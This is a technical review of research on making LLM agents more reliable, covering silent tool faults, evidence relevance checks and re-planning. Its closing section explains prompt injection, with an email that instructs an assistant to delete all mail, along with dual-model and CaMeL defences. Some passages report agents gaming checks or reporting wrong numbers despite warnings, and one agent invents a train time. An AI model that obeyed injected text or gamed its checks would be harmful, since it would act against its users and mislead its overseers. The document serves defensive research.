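The warning barely reduced wrong answers, even though the agents noticed it. Their average stated confidence dropped from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and in 40% of the wrong answers they mentioned the problem but still reported the number. Permission to say that the count could not be determined greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but some models used it far more than others, and their rates of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. Permission without a check had almost no effect, leaving 73.3% of answers wrong. When the software withheld the value, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

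Dip and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. They varied the evidence it saw and what happened to the results it rejected. The figures are rates of wrong answers.

| Evidence given to the judge | Agent receives the verdict as advice | Software blocks rejected results |
|---|---|---|
| Request and result only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Also the results of the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra queries, the judge had no evidence that a count was wrong. A count of 100 looks as reasonable as a count of 70, and reading the number more carefully cannot reveal that the API ignored a filter. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with faults, but also 13.9% of those without. Its verdict still made little difference when given only as advice, because agents reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. A ReWOO solver has much the same limitation as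 the judge without the extra queries.

SilentGuard's gain comes from abstaining rather than recovering correct answers. It reduced correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%, largely because one of the six faults affects only queries containing "not". The check sends such queries, but answering the questions doesn't require them, so SilentGuard withheld correct counts. Retrying would have helped little with most of the other faults, since the API would have returned the same wrong count.

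Having the software remove the failed number also matters. In a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept trying new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

### Stronger models and real APIs

Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, took the same test. Without a check, Sol gave the most wrong answers, but it responded to warnings far better than the other two.

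| Model | No check | Warning | Warning, with permission to abstain | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

On average, withholding cut the models' wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Telling the models to run the count test themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%. But they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free questions correctly, down from 92.1%, presumably because they declined most of them.

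In a test on nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave the seven open-weight models documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, a smaller reduction than on the test catalog, but here correct answers also rose, from 3.5% to 69.5%.

The count identity was not responsible for this. SilentGuard also compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names before the call runs. With this check alone, 21.0% of answers were still wrong. Rejecting the request makes a silent failure explicit, so the agent can correct the name and try again. The check worked less well on four APIs whose filters go inside a search string, where 29% to 57% of answers stayed wrong, compared with at most 6% on the other five.

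Checking names against a list does not catch bad values. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for the wildlife database iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with the name check alone. SilentGuard can also test a filter by changing its value and checking whether the count changes. This test reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of responses were correct and the rest were abstentions.

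### Does a check beat abstaining at random?

An agent that abstains more often usually gives fewer wrong answers, whether or not it abstains on the right questions. Gurram therefore compared a simple monitor with random abstention. The monitor stops a run at the second tool or validation error and rejects any final answer containing a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per run.

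With GPT-4o mini, the monitor did better than random abstention under one scoring method and worse under another. It abstained on a third of 600 tasks, which cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% under a crude word-matching score. Abstaining at random on as many tasks would have cut them to 37.1%. Gurram then rescored 475 of the tasks with the program that checks answers against correct tool results. The monitor had abstained on 186 of these, and without it the agent got 100 of the 186 wrong. A random choice of 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers, since the agent got about 70% of all 475 tasks wrong.

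The number rule fired on harmless text, such as list numbering or parts of dates. The error rule can find only explicit failures. When Gurram gave a tool a wrong but valid argument, the error rule fired in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the argument was left unchanged.

SilentGuard does much better than random abstention on the faults it was built for. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents without a check would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Random abstention would leave the error rate among the answers at 24.6%.

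SilentGuard's advantage nearly disappears on unfamiliar faults. After finishing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran the software on 216 tasks without a language model. With the check, wrong counts fell from 132 to 53, but correct counts also fell from 84 to 41. Of the 94 counts that SilentGuard released, 56% were wrong, compared with 61% without the check. Some of the new faults satisfied the count identity, and others made it fail even though the original count was right.

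Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, in which the software recalculates a failed count by another route. On the new faults, it released 79 correct counts, more than SilentGuard did, but also 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. In a placeholder plan, a repair like that would put a wrong number in `#E1` and mark it as verified.

### What happens to the steps that need a withheld value

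None of these trials withheld a value inside a placeholder plan, but the catalog example shows what the software would have to do. Suppose the user asks what share of tumor samples have the status `pass`:

```
#E1 = Count[tumor samples with status pass]
#E2 = Count[all tumor samples]
#E3 = Calculator[#E1 / #E2]
```

If the API ignores the status filter, an unchecked plan calculates 100 / 100 and the solver reports that all the samples passed, when only 70% did. With SilentGuard's check, the software withholds `#E1`, so `#E3` has no valid input.

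The software must then treat `#E1` as a failed step instead of storing the notice about the withheld count as text. It must also cancel `#E3` but let `#E2` finish. The solver can report that there are 100 tumor samples and that the share with the status `pass` is unknown. Its prompt should explicitly allow that answer, or the model may supply a figure from memory.

A warning is harder to use in a placeholder plan. The calculator cannot read it, and if the software attaches it only to `#E1`, the result in `#E3` looks sound. The software would have to copy the warning to every result that depends on `#E1`, directly or indirectly, so that the solver sees it. Even then, the solver might report the number anyway, like the agents that did so after being warned.

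Exact checks like the count identity are not always available. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations from 13 public APIs and found an exact check for all 43 searches and lists, but for only 5 of 16 lookups by identifier. The *Doctor Strange* plan looks up single facts, so it would mostly need weaker checks.

Software can handle temporary faults by calling every tool twice and keeping the second result, so no model has to detect the fault. On ToolMaze's one-time silent faults, step-by-step agents with this rule completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the rule also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so it is suitable only for steps that read data.

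## Trials of relevance checks on retrieved evidence

A search result can be true and well formed but still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks how old the director of *12 Years a Slave* was when the film came out in 2013. The planner generates the same three steps as for *Doctor Strange*, and the first search correctly returns `Steve McQueen`. The second search, for `birth year of Steve McQueen`, returns a page about the American actor of that name, who was born in 1930. The calculator subtracts 1930 from 2013, and the solver outputs 83. The correct answer is 44, because the British director was born in 1969.

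A schema check passes this result because `1930` is a whole number in a sensible range. A relevance check compares the page with what the step was meant to find, but after substitution the query contains only a name, and the actor's page fully matches it. A grader could catch the mistake only if it also had the information that the intended Steve McQueen directed *12 Years a Slave*.

### Checking a page before its answer fills a placeholder

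In *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model first compares a page's title and opening sentence with the person or thing the step concerns. If the page describes someone or something else, the model labels the evidence irrelevant and calls for a new search. Otherwise, it copies a supporting quote of 5 to 20 words, and a smaller model judges whether the quote implies the step's claim.

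*REAP* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a question-answering system, also called REAP, built around a plan with placeholders. For each step, a model writes a statement, the text that supports it, the reasoning that connects them, and a label of direct answer, partial clue or failure, so the system stores more than a value. A direct answer goes into the later questions. After a partial clue or a failure, a model decides whether the finding is good enough or the plan has to change.

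When no passage supports an answer, the variable can stay unresolved while the system searches again. *D²Plan* (Luo, Wu and Feng, 2026) uses placeholders such as `#A_1` and lets the model rewrite a failed query a fixed number of times before it revises the plan. *Weaver* (Zheng, Mao and Shi, 2026) searches a user's past conversations for preferences. It delays each later search until the variables that search needs have enough support and no unresolved conflict. If new evidence undermines a conclusion, Weaver reopens it and reassesses whatever depended on it.

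In *Credible Plan-Driven RAG Method for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a step's provisional answer by using it as a new search query. They revise the answer based on the results before filling in the next question. This could catch a misreading, but if the provisional answer describes the actor, the second search may find more pages about the actor.

REAP and D²Plan have features of both kinds of agent. Their plans contain placeholders, but a model reads the outcome of each step before the next one runs. ReWOO would need at least one extra model call between the worker and the substitution to do the same.

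### Which question should the grader use?

Relevance grading began with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. Corrective RAG (Yan et al., 2024) uses a trained evaluator to label each passage correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the label determines how the system proceeds. Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2024) instead trains the answering model to grade the retrieved text by emitting special tokens. Both improved on ordinary RAG, but Kumar (2026) points out in *Verification Without Sufficiency* that both grade one passage at a time and were tested mostly on questions a single passage can answer.

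That approach works poorly on chained questions. In one of Kumar's examples, the question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is in a passage about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names, so a grader that compares this passage with the whole question is likely to discard it.

Kumar measured the damage by removing the filter. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered questions from five retrieved passages, from only those that passed the filter, or from exactly the passages it needed. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of chained Wikipedia questions. The MuSiQue column covers only two-step questions.

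| Passages supplied | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 47.0% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Those that passed the filter | 33.6% | 27.8% | 9.7% |
| Exactly those needed | 55.0% | 42.2% | 40.9% |

The filter let through fewer than half of the needed passages. The last row shows that better selection would help a lot, but none of the practical selection methods Kumar tried significantly outperformed keeping everything. On HotpotQA, the filter trailed the best of those methods by 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 19.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The gap probably grew because the larger model could have used the deleted evidence.

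Grading passages against the step's own question works much better. For later steps in MuSiQue, Kumar filled each placeholder with the correct earlier answer and graded passages against the resulting question. The probability that the grader ranked a needed passage above an unneeded one rose from 0.546, close to chance, to 0.840. This repair suits placeholder plans well because they already contain such questions. Kumar did not test whether this grading also improved the final answers.

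The 0.840 figure depends on correct earlier answers. When a 7-billion-parameter model instead wrote the follow-up question from the top retrieved passage, the figure was 0.637, and it fell back to 0.546 where that passage was the wrong one. Errors in placeholder plans should affect retrieval similarly. Once `Sam Raimi` has been wrongly inserted into the query for a birth year, a page about Raimi is relevant to that query. A relevance check is therefore most likely to catch the error at the step where it starts.

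### Removing the check from planned systems

Two of the systems with placeholders, REAP and D²Plan, offer more direct evidence. The REAP scores below are F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. The D²Plan scores are the percentage of answers that a language-model judge marked correct.

| System and question set | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| REAP, HotpotQA | 65.1 | 68.0 |
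| REAP, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| REAP, MuSiQue | 34.8 | 38.3 |
| REAP, Bamboogle | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| D²Plan, FRAMES | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| D²Plan, FRAMES questions with five or more steps | 13.0% | 20.7% |

The REAP tests used Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of the first three sets and on all 125 in Bamboogle. The gains are consistent but modest, and Zhu and colleagues removed explicit reasoning together with verification, so the check may not account for all of the gain. Ignoring partial clues lowered scores by a similar amount, between 2.5 and 3.4 points. This is a reason not to use a strict pass-or-fail grader, which would discard a passage that only helps to locate the answer.

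In D²Plan, a separate model called the Purifier judges whether the retrieved documents help with the current sub-question, and passes on either the relevant facts or a short summary. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the main model on raw search results. The large gain on the longest FRAMES questions is uncertain because the sample was apparently small. The published percentages fit a rise from 12 to 19 correct answers out of 92. The Purifier also cut the average context from 5,180 tokens to 1,883, so shorter input may explain some of the improvement.

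When Luo and colleagues classified failures, D²Plan was less likely than two other search agents to reason from irrelevant results without trying to fix them. In a larger share of its failures, it recognized that the results were irrelevant but could not find better ones.

The check may matter less for single questions, which have no later steps for an irrelevant passage to affect. *VeriCite* (2025) reports that removing an entailment check in an experiment with Llama 3 8B had a negligible effect on the correctness of answers, although the check made their citations more reliable.

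### When an agent closes a question too early

An unresolved variable is useful only if the system can determine when to resolve it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* with ExecutionRAG, a step-by-step agent that keeps a list of sub-questions. Each entry is marked pending, active, resolved or retired, and records the passages that support it. The agent searches for passages to resolve an open entry and answers when no open entries are left, or gives a partial answer if its search budget runs out first.

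Their motivating example is the question of who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent without a register may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage. As with the two Steve McQueens, the pages about Nell are accurate but concern the wrong person.

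On 1,000 MuSiQue questions with GPT-4o mini, the register lowered wrong answers attributed to missing evidence from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Abstentions rose from 7% to 13% of the wrong answers, and reasoning errors from 9% to 26%.

Part of this shift comes from how errors were labelled. If ExecutionRAG marked an entry resolved before it had the necessary passage, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. The comparison agent has no register, so the same mistake usually counted as missing evidence. The fall in missing-evidence errors from 382 to 234 therefore overstates how much evidence the register recovered. The change in total errors is a safer measure, and its small size suggests that keeping a variable open helps little if the model then marks it resolved on weak evidence.

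### Answering afresh from the collected text

A check can also come after the agent finishes reading. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, let a step-by-step agent read up to six paragraphs while it lists what it still needs and what it has concluded. Software copies every sentence the agent reads into a store that the model cannot edit. When reading ends, the software ignores any answer the agent proposed and calls the same model again with only the question and the stored sentences.

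In one run, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but still proposed a wrong answer. The fresh call did not include that answer or the reasoning behind it, and it correctly returned Mary.

Diehl and Lim tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs. The figures are averages over the six combinations of model and question set.

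| Method | F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step agent | 47.9 | 3.24 |
| Check and revise each action | 47.5 | 35.29 |
| Up to five attempts with written feedback | 58.6 | 12.41 |
| Evidence-Inference Reconstruction | 66.9 | 4.85 |
| One call with every paragraph | 65.6 | 1 |

The five-attempt method even had outside help, because it stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference. The last row shows that, with so few paragraphs, a model that read them all and answered once did almost as well. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from answering directly from source text.

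A search over 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs better isolates the effect of the fresh call, because Diehl and Lim could compare the agent's own answer with the fresh one in the same run. Among runs in which the agent had submitted a valid answer, F1 rose from 43.6 to 64.8 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 55.0 to 61.9 with Haiku 4.5. Some of this gain may reflect tidier wording. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the fresh call turned 254 answers into exact matches and lost 33 existing exact matches.

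The fresh call cannot use a fact that no search found. In the tests with supplied paragraphs, 2,758 of the 6,000 answers did not match the reference exactly, and in 1,248 of those cases the agent had missed at least one necessary paragraph. Repeating the final call on the same evidence fixed 1.36% of these 1,248 answers, while adding the missing paragraphs fixed 26.84%. Most of them still did not match when the evidence was complete.

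ReWOO's solver already runs as a single call at the end, but its prompt also includes the plan sentences, such as "Find the director's birth year" beside `1930`. To copy the new method, the software would store the full search results and withhold the plan sentences and extracted values. In the *12 Years a Slave* run, the solver would then receive evidence that Steve McQueen directed the film and that an actor with that name died in 1980. It could reject 83, but its evidence would not include the year 1969, so it should abstain.

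Other designs check a proposed answer instead of starting again. In *Demystifying deep search* (2025), the solver must link every claim to a stored piece of evidence. A verifier returns unsupported answers with feedback while the solver can still search. *STEC* (2026) describes a verifier that chooses among candidate answers by comparing the evidence for and against each.

### Extra calls, false alarms and shared mistakes

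In a five-step plan with five passages per search, grading each passage individually adds 25 model calls to ReWOO's two main calls, while grading each step's passages together adds five. The extra calls do not necessarily slow the agent down. D²Plan's Purifier reduced total running time on FRAMES from 432 to 381 seconds because the main model had less text to read.

False alarms may be the more serious drawback. StepGap caught 73.1% of the evidence problems in 181 human-labeled steps, and 71.0% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it also flagged about four in ten of the sound steps. Using the stronger GPT-5 mini for every part of the check produced more false alarms, because the model flagged nearly every step.

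Asking a model whether it needs more evidence brings a similar problem. When Diehl and Lim let the model request up to two more paragraphs, it did so for 48.6% of questions, but a necessary paragraph was missing for only about half of those requests. The extra paragraphs led to 211 new exact matches and the loss of 83 existing ones, with about 37% more calls.

A grader can also err because of the planner's mistakes, since it uses a question the planner wrote. If that question is `birth year of Steve McQueen`, even a perfect grader should accept the actor's page. The planner could avoid this by writing `birth year of #E1, director of 12 Years a Slave`, since the description is available before any tool runs. D²Plan trains its model to make later questions self-contained in this way. In the *Doctor Strange* plan, a wrong first result would then produce `birth year of Sam Raimi, director of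 the 2016 film Doctor Strange`, which contains a contradiction that the search engine and the grader could detect.

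## Trials of re-planning after a failed step

If a check rejects `Sam Raimi`, the plan still lacks a director. Ordinary code can then retry the call or switch to another tool. Rewriting the steps that depend on the failed one, or the whole remaining plan, takes another call to the planner.

### Four responses to the same failure

Suppose a user asks how many years older the director of *Doctor Strange* is than its lead actor, going by birth year:

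```
#E1 = Search[director of the 2016 film Doctor Strange]
#E2 = Search[birth year of #E1]
#E3 = Search[lead actor of the 2016 film Doctor Strange]
#E4 = Search[birth year of #E3]
#E5 = Calculator[#E4 - #E2]
```

A check rejects `#E1` after the first three steps have run. By then the software has stored `Sam Raimi`, `1959` and `Benedict Cumberbatch`.

| Response | Steps 1 and 2 | `#E3` | Step 4 | Step 5 |
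|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Run again | Kept | Runs as planned | Runs as planned |
| Another tool | Run again, with a film database for step 1 | Kept | Runs as planned | Runs as planned |
| Partial re-planning | Rewritten | Kept | Runs as planned | Rewritten |
| Full re-planning | Rewritten | Kept if the planner receives it | Rewritten | Rewritten |

`#E3` stays valid because it doesn't depend on `#E1`. The software can find the results that do by following the arrows in the dependency graph, and it has to discard them. One of these is `1959`, even though it is Raimi's correct birth year. If the software reran only step 1 and kept `1959`, the calculator would subtract 1959 from 1976 and return 17 instead of 10.

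A retry suits a timeout, but here it would probably return Raimi again, whereas querying a film database instead might not. Partial re-planning helps when the steps were wrong, for instance if the search returns a whole page and the plan needs another step to extract the name. Full re-planning lets the planner try a different route, but it may also spoil step 4, which was correct. The new plan also needs new variable names, because if the planner starts again from `#E1`, a later step could receive an old value.

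### Sending results back to the planner

Kim and colleagues built full re-planning into LLMCompiler. The Executor sends its results back to the planner, which writes a new set of steps and dependencies for the Task Fetching Unit to dispatch. The cycle repeats until the agent can answer.

They tested this loop on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 2, 4, 4 and 7, one solution is 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. In each round, one tool proposes ways to combine two of the numbers, another rates the results, and a third keeps the most promising. The planner needs these results to plan the next round, so it re-plans whenever none has reached 24.

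On 100 games with GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved 75.33% and took 83.6 seconds on average. Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches in similar rounds but one step at a time, solved 74% and took 241.2 seconds. The test therefore compared speed on a task that needs re-planning. It didn't measure recovery from tool failures, because it injected none.

In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a planner writes high-level steps for navigating websites, and a second model, the executor, turns them into clicks and typing. After each action, the planner receives the current page and the earlier plans and actions, then writes a new plan. For example, if the user wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan cannot include the contributor's name. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner writes the name into the remaining steps.

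Here a model reads the result and copies it into the plan, whereas ReWOO's software inserts it without a model reading it first. The planner can therefore notice that a search returned nothing, but it has to run at every step, which loses much of ReWOO's token savings.

The full Plan-and-Act system completed 57.58% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a web-navigation benchmark. That score reflects training on synthetic plans and actions, not just re-planning. With untrained models, Plan-and-Act raised success only from 9.85% to 14.21%. Calling the planner more often is of limited use if it writes poor plans.

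### What a single revision adds

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter system that writes long research reports. The system plans a dependency graph of searches and summaries, runs the searches, and revises the graph once. The software then runs only the new or changed searches and reuses the results of the others. For comparison, Hussain, Wu and Lu trained a version that had to keep its first plan.

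| Benchmark | First plan kept | One revision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchBench | 35.1 | 41.8 |
| HealthBench | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| ResearchQA-Mini | 67.5 | 71.4 |

The planner revised every plan, whether or not a search had failed, so these gains reflect adapting to search results in general. The planner also uses the revision to choose up to four web pages to read in full, and this extra text may account for some of the improvement.

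Hussain and colleagues fix the plan after this revision because that makes training easier. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive. If the planner could intervene again while the system was writing, runs would vary in length, and it would be much harder to work out which decisions had led to the reward. A fixed plan lets them train planning and writing separately. Separate training scored 41.8 on DeepResearchBench, compared with 37.1 when they trained both together on a reward for the final answer. They don't argue that fixed plans produce better answers, and they suggest re-planning during execution as future work.

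### Repairing part of a plan or starting again

In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step agents that write a plan before acting. PIVOT adds four prompts. The agent must first plan its steps and describe a successful result for each. After every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with the plan. After a failed call, it must diagnose the problem and try a different approach. Before answering, it checks its answer against every requirement in the request.

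When a step lacks support, PIVOT keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest. On travel-planning tasks, this scored 5.6 points higher than re-planning from the original request with the same diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues saw a rival method's full re-plans fix one part of a trip and break another, for example by changing a flight and losing a planned attraction. These findings support keeping `#E3` in the film example. PIVOT also rewrites later steps that don't depend on the unsupported one, so a dependency graph could preserve more of the plan.

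They also removed each prompt in turn. The scores below are averages over five models on the travel tasks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.1 |
| PIVOT | 63.8 |
| PIVOT without the initial plan | 52.4 |
| PIVOT without the regular comparisons | 59.6 |
| PIVOT without revision after a failure | 53.0 |
| PIVOT without the final check | 50.5 |

Removing the revision prompt erased the gain over ReAct, but so did removing the initial plan or the final check. The prompts evidently depend on one another, so the 10.8-point drop does not measure the effect of re-planning alone.

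New searches would not have fixed many of the failures. In 44–47% of cases, the agent had retrieved all the necessary data but ignored some of it when assembling the answer. In ReWOO, this error would occur in the solver. On GAIA, a set of general questions that often need web searches, the agents more often failed to find the evidence at all, and repeating a search returned the same results. PIVOT's average gain over ReAct on GAIA was only 3.5 points.

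The step that needs rewriting may come well before the visible error. For 20 failed trips, Zhang and colleagues kept the first few steps of the run, let a model continue from there, and looked for the last point at which the model could still succeed. That point fell in the middle of the run in 14 cases, at the first step in four, and at the last step in two. In one run, a train search returned only a 16:30 departure. The agent invented a 6:40 train and built an impossible schedule around it, and the repair took eight new tool calls.

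### Limiting the agent to one repair

*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) tested a plan-then-execute agent that can repair its plan only once. Code runs the steps and retries failed calls according to fixed rules. It then calculates a trust score, which starts at 1 and falls with each failed call and each empty or very short result. If the score is too low, or a step fails beyond recovery, the planner rewrites the plan.

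The agent therefore makes two or three language-model calls in total. If the original plan has *L* steps, the repaired plan has *L*′ steps, and each step allows *r* retries, the number of tool calls is at most

$$(L+L')(1+r)$$

For two five-step plans with two retries per step, the limit is 30 calls.

Enabe compared the agent with ReAct on 50 questions from each of six question sets, using four models. The agent had the higher exact-match score in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but on HotpotQA it scored lower than ReAct with three of the four models and trailed by 13 points on average. Enabe attributes this to questions whose second search depends on what the first one finds.

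Placeholders can handle many such questions. In 2023, ReWOO matched 30.4% of HotpotQA's reference answers exactly, whereas Enabe's agent matched between 2% and 12% with newer models. The samples and prompts differ, but planning ahead is unlikely to fully explain Enabe's lower scores. Some ReAct scores also look odd. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ReAct got none of the 50 questions taken from Google searches right, possibly because wordy answers failed the exact-match test. Enabe doesn't report results without the repair call, so the call's effect is unknown.

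### Revising the plan before any tool runs

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested revising a plan before a step-by-step agent followed it. In one version, a model first checked that the planned tools existed, their inputs had the right form, any required conditions held, and references to earlier results worked. If the plan failed this check, the planner revised it.

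They recorded both final success and the share of runs in which every tool call was executable. With GPT-5.4 and 200 tasks from each benchmark, the results were:

| Benchmark | Plan | Every call executable | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | Unchecked | 47% | 94% |
| BFCL multi-turn | Checked | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked | 48% | 69% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked | 94% | 63% |

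A step-by-step agent can succeed despite making an invalid call because it can correct the mistake. With unchecked plans, 106 of the BFCL runs included an invalid call, and 88% of those still succeeded. For example, an agent might fail to delete a contact, look up the contact's identifier and try again. Code running a placeholder plan cannot add that lookup, so checking the plan in advance should be more valuable for placeholder plans.

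This check cannot catch a bad tool result, because it finishes before any tool runs. It also gave no clear benefit on airline and retail customer-service tasks. In a separate comparison on those tasks, a GPT-5.4 checker raised the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies may make advance plans out of date.

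### Training models to recover

Models can also learn recovery from examples. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained step-by-step agents on more than 50,000 runs in which GPT-5 had supplied recoveries from tool failures. When a call fails, the trained agent looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the response recommended for it, such as retrying, reformatting the call, switching tools or stopping.

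With Gemma 3 12B, the recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. It was 61.4% without looking up stored failures, so the training and the lookup both seem to help. A version trained only on successful runs recovered from 32.76% of failures, which suggests that ordinary practice with tools isn't enough. But the improvement also made runs longer, from about 2.1 to 3.2 steps per task.

These recovery rates may be too optimistic because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools, and graded the runs against guidelines that listed the expected recoveries. The stored failures could still help in a placeholder plan, where code could match an error message to a response without waiting for a model to process it.

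### Recognizing that a step has failed

Recovery can begin only after a person, a model or code has recognized the result as bad. The ToolMaze agents, for instance, recovered far less often from silent faults than from explicit ones. PALADIN's lookup starts from a detected error. Enabe's trust score does not depend on what a result means, so if the search wrongly returned `Sam Raimi`, every call would still succeed and the repair would never start. Plan-and-Act's planner would read the name, but it might accept it.

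PIVOT's results indicate how much it matters that an agent recognizes its failure. In a second set of runs, the agent received feedback from the benchmark's own evaluator on which requirements it had failed to meet, but not on how to meet them. The scores are again averages over five models.

| Source of feedback | Travel | Shopping | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 53.1 | 34.3 | 45.1 |
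| The agent's own judgment | 63.8 | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| The benchmark's evaluator | 68.6 | 89.5 | 55.9 |

On the shopping tasks, the agents could usually fix a mistake once they knew about it, but they often failed to find it themselves. On GAIA, knowing that an answer was wrong helped much less, because it did not supply the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat performance with the evaluator's feedback as an upper bound, since a deployed agent would not have that feedback.

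### Loops, cost and second emails

More attempts do not always help. Kim and colleagues found that ReAct with Llama 2 70B made more than four calls on about 10% of HotpotQA's comparison questions. It answered fewer than 10% of those questions correctly, while LLMCompiler answered about half of them correctly with two searches each. A third search helped ReAct when the first had failed and another name worked better, but this happened in under 3% of cases. PlanBench-XL's agents also gained little from messages telling them to keep exploring.

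PIVOT allows three revisions per task to prevent endless loops. A planner without a record of what has already failed can waste all three on the same idea, so PIVOT's prompt also forbids repeating a query. In one run, a search for a restaurant the user had requested returned "not found", and the agent left the restaurant out of the trip. A later repair found it by searching in other ways.

Repairing part of a run can also use fewer tokens than repeating all of it. On the travel and shopping tasks it solved, PIVOT added about a quarter as many tokens as two methods that reran the whole task with the failed attempt in the prompt.

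Repeating a search is usually harmless, unlike repeating an email. Suppose the film plan had a sixth step that emailed the answer. If the agent had already sent "17 years" when the check rejected `#E1`, re-planning could not recall the message, and the agent would have to send a correction in a second email. A retry could also send a duplicate if the first message went out but the tool timed out before confirming it. A full re-plan could also send a duplicate if the planner had no record that the email had been sent.

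The software should therefore record completed actions as well as results, pass that record to the planner, and check whether a message went out before sending it again. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as important emails. The person approving a retry would also need to see the record, or a duplicate would look like a first attempt. Enabe's agents used only Wikipedia tools, and DecomposeR only searched and read web pages, so neither trial could have exposed the problem of duplicate messages.

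## Security designs that hide tool results from the planner

Most re-planning methods send tool results back to the planner, which exposes it to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or other tool result includes text worded as a command, and the language model may follow it as if the user had written it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to delete them all. The model receives the request and the email as one stretch of text and cannot reliably treat only the request as instructions.

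Fixing the plan in advance limits the damage that hostile tool results can do. ReWOO's planner finishes before any tool runs, so text in a search result cannot add a step or choose a different tool, but it can still change the values that later steps use. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* describes a plan that finds a company report, summarizes it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Hostile text in the report cannot make the agent send an extra email, but it can get into the planned one through substitution, the same mechanism that puts `Sam Raimi` into a search query.

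### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison's pattern divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, stores the results and gives the privileged model only their names.

To summarize an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and returns only a notice that the summary is finished. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display `$VAR2`.

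ReWOO hides tool results from its planner in much the same way, though to save tokens. In both designs, the planner may not detect a tool error. In the security design, if `$VAR1` held an error message, the quarantined model might summarize the error, and the privileged model would still receive only a notice that the summary was finished.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a weakness that Google DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from some meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, the document could go to the wrong person even though every step follows the plan.

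DeepMind's system, CaMeL (2025), addresses this by recording where each value came from. Its planning model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, a program that emails Bob might read:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = extract("Bob's email address", email, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Remember our meeting")
```

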